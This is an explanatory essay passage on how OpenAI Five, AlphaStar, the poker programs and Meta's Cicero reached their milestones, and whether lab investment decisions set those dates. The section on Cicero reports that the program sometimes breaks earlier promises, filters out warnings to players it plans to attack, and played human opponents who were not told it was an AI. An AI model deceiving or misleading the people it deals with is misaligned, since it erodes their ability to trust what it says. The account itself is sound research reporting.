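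In the spring or early summer of 2017 the team, then about ten people, settled on the smaller goal of playing a one-against-one version of the game that August at The International, the yearly world championship. The bot first beat the team's semi-professional tester on 8 July. At the championship it beat Dendi, one of the best-known players. Brockman recalls that the team put its chances at about even beforehand, and that its estimates swung wildly from night to night. The team knew how much effort was going in and still couldn't forecast its own result a few weeks ahead, and an outsider who knew the budget would hardly have done better over that period.

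The full game looked much further off. The day after Dendi's defeat, the machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan wrote in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot And I Have Opinions* (2017) that one-against-one play was mostly about fine control of a single character. He expected the larger strategy of the team game to be the hard part.

### How OpenAI Five learned

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that played the team game. Five copies of one neural network, which has about 159 million parameters, each control one hero. Between seven and eight times a second, each copy receives some 16,000 values describing what its team can see and picks one of 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions. The values come from the game's software rather than the screen, because drawing every frame would have multiplied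 the cost of the project.

OpenAI's Dota 2 system earned 5 points for a win. Wins were too rare for it to learn much from them alone, so OpenAI added smaller rewards for things good players consider useful, such as collecting gold, and penalties such as −1 for dying. It also subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, so that one side's gain was the other's loss. A setting called team spirit, τ, controlled how much of their rewards teammates shared. If hero i earned ρᵢ and the team's average was ρ̄, the hero received (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄. A low τ early in training let each hero learn from its own mistakes, and at τ = 1 all five shared equally.

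The learning algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in July 2017. Part of the network predicts how much reward a hero will collect from the current moment on. If an action turns out better than predicted, the difference, called the advantage A, is positive, and training makes that action more likely. The danger is overreacting to one batch of games. PPO therefore takes the ratio r of the action's new probability to its old one and maximises the average of

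min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ),

where clip holds r between the two limits and ε is a small number, commonly 0.2. Once a probability has moved by about that proportion in the direction A favours, the network gains nothing from pushing it further in that round. OpenAI Five played its latest version in 80% of its training games and older versions in the other 20%.

Rewards count for less the further off they are. With a discount factor γ and 0.133 seconds per step, the horizon over which they matter is H = 0.133 / (1 − γ) seconds, or about three minutes when γ is 0.9993. Berner and colleagues took a trained agent, trained it further with longer horizons, and found that it kept getting stronger up to the longest they tried, six to twelve minutes.

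OpenAI took on Dota 2 because the game seemed out of reach of existing methods, according to OpenAI (2019). The lab expected to need new ones, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, where one part of a program sets goals and another carries them out. Instead, an existing kind of algorithm turned out to be enough when scaled up, although most of the research effort went into scaling it. Brockman said in GameDaily's *Games Pushing AI to New Heights* that most people in the field had doubted the approach.

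### From two defeats to the win over OG

The main training run began on 30 June 2018 and ended on 22 April 2019. An earlier version had already played some matches, under rules that removed much of the game. Clayton, writing for PCGamesInsider in mid-2018, noted that they disabled invisibility and warding, the placing of devices that watch parts of the map. OpenAI lifted restrictions as the project went on. The matches that Berner and colleagues list are these:

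| Date | Opponent | Won–lost | Choice of heroes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2018 | OpenAI staff and audience teams | 4–0 | Same heroes on both sides |
| 5 August 2018 | Team of commentators | 2–1 | Drafted by the teams; by the audience in the game lost |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 | Drafted |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese veterans, at The International | 0–2 | Line-ups set in advance |
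| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 | Set in advance, then drafted |
| 16 January 2019 | SG e-sports | 4–0 | Mixed |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 | Drafted |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2–0 | Drafted |

The Outline described the August losses as a sound defeat that ended an impressive run. OpenAI had by then put nearly all the project's computing power into one model, so it could add more only by training that model for longer. Training compute rose eightfold between August and April, to about 800 petaflop/s-days. The April version won 99.9% of its games against the August version, though they played on a newer release of Dota 2 that only the April version had trained on.

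Valve kept changing Dota 2 and OpenAI kept changing its network, so the team used a technique it called surgery to continue training without starting again. To add units to the network, for example, the engineers gave them random incoming connections and set their outgoing connections to zero. The enlarged network played exactly as before, and further training could bring the new units into use. The team performed surgery more than twenty times in ten months, the last time about a week before the match with OG. Berner and colleagues estimate that retraining from scratch after every change would have taken forty months instead of ten, though they acknowledge that they would have made fewer changes in that case.

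OpenAI estimated that training the version of OpenAI Five that beat OG took 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days of compute, or about 6.7 × 10^22 operations. This counts only the processors that updated the network, which accounted for roughly 30% of the cost of the run. The rest of the cost came from running the training games, choosing moves in them, and overheads. The compute figure also leaves out failed experiments.

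From 18 to 21 April OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five, which won 7,215 of 7,257 games (99.4%) and lost to only 29 of 3,193 teams. The human side quit in 3,140 of the games it lost, sometimes before play had started. Without those games OpenAI Five's win rate is 99.0%, so quitting didn't inflate the result by much. These games were a harder test of robustness than the OG match, because thousands of people were looking for a trick that worked.

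They still played a restricted version of Dota 2, with 17 of its 117 heroes. OpenAI had removed the items that let one player control several units. It also used handwritten rules to choose which items and abilities the AI's heroes acquired and to control their couriers, the units that carry purchases from the shop.

Over about two months between May and July 2019, the team trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch, using the final settings and game version. Rerun used 150 petaflop/s-days of compute, a fifth of the original amount, and won more than 98% of its games against the version that had defeated OG.

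### DeepMind opens StarCraft II to researchers

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other's buildings on a map they can only partly see. Each picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and call for different strategies. People had been writing bots for the original StarCraft and entering them in yearly competitions for about a decade, so DeepMind chose a challenge the field already recognised, whereas OpenAI had considered several games before choosing Dota 2.

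In November 2016, the month OpenAI picked Dota 2, DeepMind announced that it would work with Blizzard, the maker of StarCraft II. In August 2017, 18 DeepMind researchers and seven Blizzard employees released a Linux version of the game, an interface for programs and a growing collection of recorded human games. Their paper, *StarCraft II: A New Challenge for Reinforcement Learning* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017), argues that research needs tasks beyond the reach of current methods, and that defeating top players would be a meaningful long-term goal.

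In their own first results, standard reinforcement-learning agents reached about novice level on small practice scenarios and made no significant progress on the full game. *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) notes that one of these agents did not win a single game against the weakest of the ten built-in opponents. Amateurs could also beat the best bots that other people had written, so in 2017 no performance trend in StarCraft was close to human level.

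The labs were following each other's work. In his 2026 testimony, Brockman said that DeepMind was working on something similar with a different game but "had nothing" yet, and that this was partly why OpenAI decided not to release its code.

### How AlphaStar learned

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2019) describes the resulting system, AlphaStar. DeepMind first trained a network for each race to predict a human player's next action, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. It then trained the networks further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. Before any reinforcement learning, the networks were rated, on average, above 84% of ranked players.

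DeepMind then trained its agents with reinforcement learning. StarCraft strategies can form a circle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so a program that trains only against its latest self, as in ordinary self-play, may cycle through them without improving. To avoid this, DeepMind used a league, a growing population that keeps frozen copies of earlier agents as opponents. A learning agent meets each frozen opponent with a probability proportional to (1 − x)^p, where x is its chance of beating that opponent and p sets how strongly the selection favours difficult opponents, so it never meets one that it always beats.

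The league also contained two kinds of specialist agents. Main exploiters were trained to find weaknesses in the three main agents (one for each race), and league exploiters were trained to find strategies that no other agent in the league could beat. A main agent played 50% of its games against opponents chosen by the formula above, 35% against itself, and 15% against earlier exploiters and opponents it could no longer beat.

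Human games remained important throughout, because a program that tries things at random will almost never find a long plan such as building an air force and using it well. Agents lost reward for straying from the imitation network and gained reward for following build orders taken from human games. In a smaller experiment, an agent with all of these aids reached an internal Elo rating of 1,540, compared with 149 for one with no human data.

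Twelve agents trained simultaneously for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's third-generation TPUs, for a total of about 16,900 TPU-days. Each agent played 16,000 games at once.

DeepMind also limited what AlphaStar could do, because a computer that issues thousands of precise commands a minute can win without much strategy. The agent had to move a camera around the map, as people do. It could take at most 22 different actions in any five seconds, and it reacted to events with a delay. Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional player who advised the team and co-wrote the paper, judged these conditions fair.

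### How strong AlphaStar was

In December 2018 an early version of AlphaStar won all ten of its games against two professionals, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz and TLO. The conditions favored the AI. It could see the map without moving a camera, and the limits on its actions were looser. Every game was Protoss against Protoss on one map, so TLO was not playing his usual race. A prototype that had to use a camera then lost a rematch to MaNa.

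The result in *Nature* comes from Blizzard's public ladder, which matches players of similar rating. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts against people who had agreed to take part in the experiment. After 44 days of training, it played 30 further games with each race and was rated 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg. This put it in the Grandmaster league, above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes this as reaching the top league without any game restrictions, but the system played on only four of the seven maps then in use. Blizzard had replaced some maps a few weeks before the test, and DeepMind chose not to retrain.

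Roughly 180 people on that one server were in the top 0.2%. TLO was rated 6,336, a little above the best of the three agents. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues use a formula in which a player rated d points above the opponent wins with probability Φ(d / 568), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. By that formula, AlphaStar's Protoss agent would win about one game in ten against someone rated 7,000, and fewer than one best-of-five match in a hundred. The rating is based on only thirty games and could be off by a fair margin, but these figures give no evidence that the agent was on par with a world champion.

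The paper reports no match with a champion such as Joona "Serral" Sotala, the Finnish player who won the world title in 2018. Serral played AlphaStar informally at BlizzCon, Blizzard's convention, in November 2019 and lost most of the games. But he was using the show's equipment instead of his own keyboard and mouse, and professionals depend heavily on their own settings. The paper acknowledges that the ladder test also didn't measure how a champion would do with several games to study the same opponent. MaNa needed only one more game to beat the camera version.

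### What fixed the two dates

| | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt date | Late December 2016 (game chosen in November) | Between November 2016 and August 2017 |
| Achievement date | 13 April 2019, win over OG | October 2019, Grandmaster rank |
| Duration | About 27 months | 26 to 35 months |
| People | Two at first, about ten in 2017, 14 main developers of the five-player system | 42 authors on the final paper, 20 of them credited equally |
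| Training compute | 770 petaflop/s-days, for network updates only | About 16,900 TPU-days, including play in the training games |
| Conditions left unmet | 100 heroes, several items, handwritten purchasing | Formal match with a champion, three of seven maps, playing from video of the screen |

The compute figures measure different things, so the table can't show which project was bigger. The durations are easier to compare and are similar.

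If the labs had started later, the milestones would probably have been delayed by almost as much. Once the software, settings and reward scheme existed, Rerun took two months to train to a superhuman level at Dota. Most of the 27 months went into getting those things right, and a team starting a year later would have had much of the same work to do. A rival might have reached superhuman play first, but DeepMind was busy with StarCraft.

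An earlier start would probably have helped much less. OpenAI tried several families of algorithm at the beginning of its Dota project, and the first to show any learning was PPO, which its researchers published seven months after the project began. Even Rerun's relatively small 150 petaflop/s-days of compute was 15 times the most used for any of the large results of 2014 to 2016. AlphaStar depended on recordings of human games, which Blizzard released in usable form only from 2017. A lab that had taken on either game in 2013 might have invented the missing methods sooner, but there is no known evidence that it would have.

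The third premise is therefore only partly true. A lab could have delayed these milestones by waiting, but it could have done little to reach them sooner. This is weaker than saying the decision fixed the date, but a forecaster who ignored the decision could still have predicted the milestones any number of years too early.

The projects also depended on decisions by the game companies. Without Valve's interface for bots, or Blizzard's interface and game recordings, either project would have taken longer or used another game. OpenAI passed over League of Legends, which was more popular than Dota 2, because it lacked the necessary software. A forecaster tracking progress in reinforcement learning would have had no reason to look at what game companies provided.

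Few forecasts date from before the projects became known, so they do little to settle the question. The researchers surveyed in mid-2016 expected AI to take about six years to reach a standard of StarCraft play that AlphaStar didn't meet. The survey had no question about Dota 2, and no dated forecast for that game from before November 2016 seems to exist. We therefore can't tell how many years ahead of expectations OpenAI was.

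### Stopping is also a decision

The Dota 2 and StarCraft II projects ended because the labs chose to end them. People who stress investment decisions usually mean the decision to start a project, but the decision to stop these two has shaped the record of AI milestones just as much. In that record, a milestone that a lab stopped pursuing looks the same as one that was too hard to reach.

At the match with OG, Brockman told the audience that this was OpenAI Five's final public event, though he expected other Dota projects (Brockman, in *OpenAI Five Finals Intro*). Two days later OpenAI announced that it was "retiring" the system as a competitor. It planned to keep using Dota 2 for work such as learning from less data and cooperation between people and machines, but did not list winning with all the heroes among its examples.

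After the 2018 defeats, OpenAI tried to widen the hero pool and spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes. Its play with the new heroes reached roughly the level of the top 5% of players and was still improving, but too slowly to be ready for the match against OG, so the team went back to a smaller pool. OpenAI suggested several possible explanations, including too small a network and too little training time, and thought the problem could be solved in principle. It didn't have time to investigate before the deadline, which it had set itself.

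The difficulty of training on all 117 heroes is uncertain. The number of possible pairings of two five-hero teams grows from about 4.9 million with 17 heroes to about 2.2 × 10^16 with 117, but this overstates the added difficulty, because much of what a player learns with one set of heroes carries over to others. OpenAI saw very little slowdown in training when it went from five heroes to 18. If compute rose in proportion to the number of heroes, a Rerun with all 117 would need about 1,000 petaflop/s-days, only about 30% more than the version that beat OG. The trouble with 25 heroes suggests that the real figure is higher, perhaps much higher.

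Money is unlikely to be the obstacle now. OpenAI spent about $30 million on computing in 2017 and expected to spend $50 billion in 2026, according to Brockman's testimony in Reuters' *OpenAI projects $50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says* (2026). After that roughly 1,700-fold increase, a full-rules attempt could cost a hundred times as much as the original project and still be a small part of the budget.

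As of October 2026, there is no public record of any program beating a champion Dota 2 team with the whole hero pool. The closest later work is *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games With Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which the Chinese games company Tencent published in 2020. (MOBA, or multiplayer online battle arena, is Dota 2's genre.) Tencent used its own game, Honor of Kings, so it controlled the software and didn't need anyone's permission.

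StarCraft II is in much the same position. Other groups have built agents for it since 2019, but there is no record of a program beating the reigning best player in a formal match on agreed terms. DeepMind could have retrained AlphaStar on the three new maps and invited Serral to a formal match. The agents' ratings rose steadily over the 44 days of training, so more training might have closed some of the gap. The match might also have exposed a weakness that a champion could exploit repeatedly. Because DeepMind stopped, nobody outside the company can tell what would have happened.

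Neither lab has explained in detail why it stopped where it did, but the incentives are easy to see. The first victory brings nearly all of the publicity. Miller (2026), covering the trial for the legal news service MLex, reports Brockman's testimony that Musk favoured turning OpenAI into a for-profit company, especially after the attention its Dota win attracted. That win must be the 2017 one-against-one match, since Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, though the report describes a victory over the world champions. A second win with a hundred more heroes would have attracted far less publicity, and the engineers and processors had other uses. By April 2019, researchers had also learned the main lesson, that existing algorithms worked at scale.

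Anyone grading the 2016 survey by its strict wording would still count the StarCraft forecast as a miss, four years after its median date. The task's difficulty may be part of the reason, but the one lab close to the goal also moved on to other work. Similarly, OpenAI Five's rating was still climbing in April 2019, and a forecaster who extended that curve would have predicted a win under full rules within a few years. The forecast would have failed even if the curve was sound, because it assumed that OpenAI would keep paying for the training.

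## Diplomacy and poker as tests of how much money was needed

The investment argument assumes that a lab needs a lot of money to win a game. Poker and Diplomacy test this better than Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft II, because DeepMind and OpenAI supplied both money and skilled people for those three games. University groups beat professional poker players in 2017 without company backing, and the best poker program of 2019 cost less than $150 to train. Meta's Diplomacy program came from a large company, but it relied on a hobby website's old game records.

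Capital means money and what it buys quickly, such as processors. Attention means capable researchers spending years on one problem. The two overlap because researchers draw salaries, but a lab can rent twice as many processors next month and can't as easily find twice as many people who know how to program a computer to bluff.

### Why poker needed different methods

In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards, both share five cards that the dealer reveals in stages, and either may bet up to all their chips. A program cannot evaluate a position as it would in chess, because the value of a bet depends on what the opponent might hold and on what the opponent thinks the program might hold. If the program bets only with strong cards, for example, the opponent will soon learn to fold.

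Poker researchers therefore aimed for a Nash equilibrium, which in a two-player game is a strategy that doesn't lose on average against any opponent, as long as the players take turns in each seat. The usual way to approach one is regret minimisation, in which the program plays against itself many times. At every decision, it works out how much more each option would have earned than its actual play, and adds this regret to a running total for that option. The next time, it picks options in proportion to their positive totals. If calling has a total regret of 30, raising has 10 and folding is below zero, it calls three times in four and raises once in four. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of all these strategies approaches an equilibrium.

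Noam Brown began a PhD on poker at Carnegie Mellon University in 2012 and later helped create Meta's Diplomacy program. He described both projects in the No Priors podcast episode *The bot Cicero can collaborate, scheme and build trust with humans*. When he started, several groups were already entering poker programs in a yearly competition and competing on scale. The last betting round has about 2.5 billion possible hands, so the programs sorted similar hands into buckets and treated all hands in a bucket alike. Brown's group used 5,000 buckets in his first year, then 30,000, then 90,000, and each new program beat the one before. The group's program won the 2014 competition, then lost clearly to professionals over 80,000 hands.

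That program had trained for about two months on a thousand processors, but during the match it acted instantly, while its human opponents stopped to think about difficult hands. Brown later calculated that searching for a better strategy during a hand would have improved the program as much as making the model and its training 100,000 times larger. In three years of work, he had scaled them up by a factor of 100.

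At that pace, scaling alone would have taken another seven and a half years to match the effect of search. A rich sponsor could not have bought the same gain with more computing either. Two months on a thousand processors is about 1.4 million processor-hours. At a cent an hour, 100,000 times as much would cost more than a billion dollars. Brown spent the next year or so on search instead.

### Three poker programs and what they cost

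Poker players measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. In the two-player game, a player who folded every hand would lose an average of 750 per hand.

| Program | Match | Hands | Margin | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack (University of Alberta and Czech universities) | 33 professionals, two-player, late 2016 | About 45,000 | 492 | About 1.5 million core-hours to prepare one of its main networks |
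| Libratus (Carnegie Mellon) | Four specialists, two-player, January 2017 | 120,000 | 147 | About 25 million core-hours, about half of it for experiments |
| Pluribus (Carnegie Mellon and Facebook) | Five professionals at a time, six-player, 2019 | 10,000 | 48 | About 12,400 core-hours for training |

DeepStack won by the widest margin, but its opponents were a mixed field, and only 11 of the 33 completed the 3,000 hands the organisers asked for. Libratus faced four of the best two-player specialists, who were competing for shares of $200,000 in prize money. Brown recalls that poker players told him they hadn't thought anyone could beat experts by such a margin. The Pluribus result is the least certain of the three, because its margin was a little under two standard errors above zero. The standard error was about 25, even after a correction for luck.

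Pluribus's training cost slightly over a cent per core-hour. At that rate, the computation for DeepStack's network would have cost about $18,000 and everything Libratus used about $290,000. Libratus ran on a publicly funded supercomputer in Pittsburgh, so its developers did not pay for that computation, and the project's own budget would understate how much it used. Even so, national research agencies routinely award sums of this size.

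Brown says Pluribus was so cheap because its search looked only a few moves ahead instead of to the end of the game. He thinks the result would have been "doable 20 years ago" if people had known the approach. The hardware part of that claim is plausible. If the price of computation halves every two years, the computation that cost $150 in 2019 would have cost about $150,000 in 1999. This would be a hardware overhang, in which enough affordable computing power exists but nobody has yet applied it.

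Poker may still not have been feasible in 1999, because a lab would also have had to invent the method within about a year, and researchers only developed the form of regret minimisation that poker programs rely on in 2007. In a 2019 interview with Facebook Research, Brown said that his work on Libratus took up the first four years of his PhD and built on decades of earlier research. A small community worked on poker for years but lacked a way to search when cards are hidden. A larger community might have found one sooner, but extra processors would not have helped much.

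Forecasters did reasonably well on poker. The median forecast in the 2016 survey was about the start of 2020. Pluribus appeared in July 2019, and no company had invested heavily in developing it.

### Why Meta's researchers chose Diplomacy

After poker, Brown and his colleagues at Facebook (now Meta) looked for another game. In 2019 people were suggesting Hanabi, Werewolf and Settlers of Catan. Brown thought a team of five could build an AI that won at Catan within a year. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar had just succeeded, and GPT-2, OpenAI's early language model, had impressed him, so he wanted a game that needed new techniques. The team tried to think of the hardest game for an AI and chose Diplomacy.

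Diplomacy dates from the 1950s and is set at the start of the First World War. Seven players, each running a European power, move armies and fleets around a map of 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres. A player who holds 18 supply centres wins outright. Before each main turn, the players talk privately in pairs and can make promises, but these are not binding. All players then submit their orders simultaneously. Equal forces block each other, so a unit seldom advances alone and a player needs support from others.

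AI researchers have worked on Diplomacy since the 1980s. Their early programs used hand-written reasoning and negotiated, if at all, in an artificial language of fixed proposals. Brown, Dinan and colleagues trace the newer work to 2019 in their supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, which Meta published in the journal Science in November 2022. In 2019, researchers trained a neural network to imitate the moves in 150,000 human games, and it played far better than the best hand-written program. It played only the "no-press" version, in which players may not talk.

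DeepMind, Facebook and a few other groups then competed at no-press Diplomacy. Facebook's SearchBot finished in the top 2% of players on the website webDiplomacy, according to *Human-level Full-Press Diplomacy (some bare facts)* (2022), a summary that a forum user posted on the day Meta announced its program. Further progress required getting humans to cooperate with the program, a problem that Go and Dota 2 don't have. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that pure self-play produced a superhuman player of a two-player version of the game but did badly in games with several humans. The program had developed its own customs about who supports whom, and people with different customs would not cooperate with it.

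Facebook responded by keeping self-play close to the way people play. Diplodocus, its 2022 no-press Diplomacy program, reached expert level this way and still found unusual plans. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked with the team, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that Diplodocus would play Germany, traditionally an army power, mainly with fleets.

### How Cicero talks and plans

Cicero, the program for the full game, joins a language model to a planner. The model has 2.7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2022. It learned general English from the internet and then trained on messages from human Diplomacy games. During a negotiation, Cicero repeats these steps:

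1. It predicts what every other player is likely to do, given the board and the conversations so far.
2. It chooses its own best move, along with a move for the player it is talking to. The second move must be one that player might plausibly make, and among those it picks the one that helps Cicero most. The team calls this pair of moves an intent.
3. The language model writes a message that fits the intent.
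4. Filters examine the message, and Cicero sends it only if it passes.
5. After every message sent or received, it recalculates the intent, and when time runs out it plays the latest one.

The human records contained messages but no intents, so the team had to add them. It trained a second model to predict a pair of players' moves from their conversation, using only conversations in which nobody seemed to be lying, and then used that model to label every message with an intent. In 126 test situations, experts judged that a basic language model's messages fitted Cicero's plan 76% of the time. The figure rose to 83% when the model was also given the state of the board, and to 93% when it was given intents as well.

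The planning method, piKL, assumes that people choose moves that are both good for them and normal for humans. Let τ(a) be the probability that a human would play move a, according to the imitation model, and Q(a) the expected score from that move. The predicted probability is then proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ),

where λ sets the weight on human habit. Suppose people play a safe move 80% of the time and a bold one 20%, and the bold move is worth 0.1 more. With λ = 1, the prediction hardly changes, and the bold move gets 22%. With λ = 0.1 it gets about 40%, and with λ = 0.03 about 88%. Cicero uses a larger λ to predict other players than to pick its own move, so it expects people to behave like people while allowing itself more freedom to play well. The expected scores come from self-play that uses the same formula.

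Cicero uses sixteen classifiers to filter out nonsense, and they caught 83% of it in a test on 362 examples. Another filter removes messages that make the intended moves less likely, and a third removes those that would lower Cicero's expected score, such as a warning to the victim of a planned attack. Despite these filters, Cicero sometimes contradicted itself. It is honest for most of the game because it talks about the move it intends to play, but it can break an earlier promise when it recalculates its move.

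### How strong Cicero was

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation turns. The human players weren't told that one of their opponents was a program, and only one raised a suspicion, in a chat after a game. The league ended each game after the turns for 1908 and gave each player a share of the points equal to the square of their number of supply centres divided by the sum of all players' squares. In a game that ended with the players holding 12, 8, 6, 4, 4, 0 and 0 centres, the player with 12 would get 52%.

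Cicero averaged 25.8% of the score in its games, about 1.8 times the one-seventh share (14.3%) an average player would get. Its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%, but that figure follows almost entirely from Cicero's, since the seven shares must add up to 100%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game and second among the 19 who played five or more. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league. These results put it among the strong players in a fast online league, but they don't show that it could beat the world's best in a long game, where negotiation counts for more.

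It is also uncertain how much the conversation contributed. Meta's own test could not separate Cicero's language from its strategy. Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, had people play against Cicero and mark the messages they thought deceptive. A later paper, *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), summarises them as concluding that Cicero won mainly through better strategy, not better communication.

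### What Cicero needed

The paper by Bakhtin and colleagues has 26 authors, 14 of them listed as equal contributors. The authors include Andrew Goff, a three-time Diplomacy world champion, and David Wu, who had built KataGo. The team chose the game in 2019 and got its result roughly three to four years later.

Training the language model on Diplomacy messages probably cost far less than the team's salaries. According to the supplement by Brown and colleagues, this training used 256 GPUs for 100,000 steps. If each step took as long as five seconds, the training would have taken under six days and cost about $107,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. This estimate leaves out the self-play training and the model's earlier training on general English, which Meta's language researchers had already done. If the 14 main contributors each spent only one year on the project, at $300,000 a year including overheads,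 they would have cost about $4.2 million. Both figures rest on assumed rates, but only a large error would reverse the comparison.

Cicero also needed data that more computing could not replace. WebDiplomacy gave Meta records of 125,261 games, of which 40,408 included messages, nearly 13 million in total. Brown had searched the internet for sites with usable records, but one popular site regularly deleted old games to save space and others refused to share theirs. He says the project would never have happened without the agreement with webDiplomacy. Other groups could not simply repeat the project, because Meta released Cicero's code and models but shared the messages only with researchers whose proposals it approved.

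Meta has published no stronger successor. Soon after the result, Brown said that single recreational games were no longer a very interesting challenge and that he wanted to work on general methods of reasoning. He later moved to OpenAI, according to TEDAI's *Noam Brown*.

### What forecasters expected of Diplomacy

In August 2021 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, a fictional history of the coming years. In its entry for 2025, AI plays Diplomacy "as well as human experts". Cicero reached that level about three years earlier, if its league result counts as expert play. Kokotajlo later wrote that the Diplomacy milestone had come sooner than he expected, but in a less general way.

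In the scenario, a developer would fine-tune a giant model by reinforcement learning and build an attractive Diplomacy website to draw in a million players for it to practise against. Meta used a small model, a specialised planner and a website that had existed for almost twenty years. A company did decide to try, but Kokotajlo had assumed much more effort than the task needed, so his date was too late. He had written the scenario as one plausible story, not as a careful estimate of a date, which limits what we can conclude from his error.

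In an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo added that Cicero was "kind of cheating" because it matched humans only when they didn't know they were facing an AI. He recalled that the team expected people to talk a known bot into giving up its pieces. Brown and colleagues give a different reason for not telling players. In their earlier no-press experiments, players had tried to identify the program so they could attack it, so a known AI would not have had a fair test. Nobody has shown how Cicero would do against people who know it is an AI.

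DeepMind researchers were cautious too. In February 2021, Yoram Bachrach, who had worked on the company's no-press Diplomacy program, said "these are early days" for games that mix cooperation and competition. He gave no date, and Cicero appeared about 21 months later.

### Language models at the table

Most forecasters don't think Cicero reached superhuman level. The forecasting site Metaculus opened a question in July 2022 on when an AI would be superhuman at Diplomacy, and it stayed open after Cicero. At one point before October 2025, *When will AI first be revealed to be superhuman* (2022) had a median of December 2026 from 98 forecasters, with the middle half of forecasts between October 2025 and September 2028. By about the end of October 2025, the median from 101 forecasters was July 2027. The median moved seven months later while language models were improving quickly, perhaps because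 people doubted that anyone would run the test soon.

Research has moved on to general language models. *Democratizing Diplomacy* supplies software that lets any of them play the full game, mostly against one another. It also mentions the recent agents Richelieu, which improves through self-play, and DipLLM, which starts from a general model and needs only light fine-tuning. As of October 2026, there is no public record of a general-purpose model repeating Cicero's test of dozens of anonymous games against people. Today's leading models are much more capable at language than Cicero's, so the absence of a result is only weak evidence that they would lose. A company could easily afford the games but would need someone who wanted to organise them.

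### Capital, data and attention

| Case | Money and computing power | Data | People | What seems to have held it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack and Libratus | Up to a few hundred thousand dollars' worth, largely on public machines | No human games needed | Small university groups, over many years | A way to search with hidden cards |
| Pluribus | Under $150 for training | No human games needed | Two lead researchers | A cheaper way to search |
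| No-press Diplomacy | Well within a large lab's means | About 150,000 games | Several competing labs from 2019 | A way to play by human customs |
| Cicero | Modest for the language model; mostly salaries | Nearly 13 million messages | 14 main contributors | The messages, and a team to work on them |

Computing power does not look like the main obstacle in any of the four cases, although for Diplomacy that depends on the cost of self-play training. They all differ considerably from AlphaGo and OpenAI Five, which ran on hundreds of processors or trained for ten months.

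Cicero still counts as a funded attempt, since it had more staff and data than earlier work on the full game. It fits the investment argument if "well-funded" means that an employer let a dozen capable people spend years on one game. Other labs worked on the version without messages between players, and only Meta's team aimed directly at the full game, so its choice in 2019 strongly influenced when the milestone was reached. Starting much earlier would not have helped, because Cicero depended on the kind of pretrained language models that barely existed before 2018.

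Investment decisions explain the timing of the poker milestone less well. Several groups had been working on poker for years, and the date depended on when one of them found the right kind of search. A forecaster who watched company budgets would have missed the milestone, and one who extended the trend in the yearly competition would have expected further gains from scale but not the jump from search. The Carnegie Mellon group that lost to professionals in 2015 beat them less than two years later.

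For both games, people close to the work had the useful information. An outsider could tell from Facebook's papers on no-press Diplomacy that a strong team was interested in the game, but no performance trend or forecast of Meta's spending would have shown the agreement with webDiplomacy.

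## The objection that labs choose games that have become solvable

A lab that wants a public victory has good reason to pick a game it can win. Its researchers read the field's papers, run small tests, and ask for a large budget when the tests go well. If labs work this way, a well-funded attempt will begin soon after a game comes within reach, and the win will follow a year or two later. The company decides to invest, but technical progress determines when. The record would also be distorted by a selection effect, because money would seem to beat games quickly when labs had spent it only on games that were nearly beaten already.

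### Two accounts of the same victory

Suppose a lab attempts a game when p × V is greater than C, where p is the lab's estimate of its chance of winning, V is the value to the lab of the publicity and knowledge a win would bring, and C is the cost of trying.

On the first account, p has been high and C affordable for years. Then V rises because the lab gets a rich new owner or a founder takes a liking to the game, and the lab makes an attempt and wins. On the second account, V stays about the same while a new method or cheaper processors raise p and lower C, until the lab is confident enough to make an attempt, which succeeds.

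Both accounts imply that most large attempts succeed, so the run of victories since 2016 can't decide between them. They differ on other points:

| What to look at | If company interest sets the date | If technical progress sets the date |
|---|---|---|
| When labs start on a game | At scattered times | Close together, soon after a new method appears |
| Attempts made years before the win | Would mostly have succeeded, given enough money | Fail |
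| Winnable games without a rich sponsor | Stay unwon for years | Are rare, because somebody soon tries |
| The performance trend | The win comes well ahead of it | The win comes close to it |

### Facebook and DeepMind on Go

In December 2014, Maddison and colleagues at Google published a neural network that predicted expert Go moves, and two researchers in Edinburgh separately did the same. Facebook began its Go program, Darkforest, in May 2015, and two people did most of the work, according to *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* (2017).

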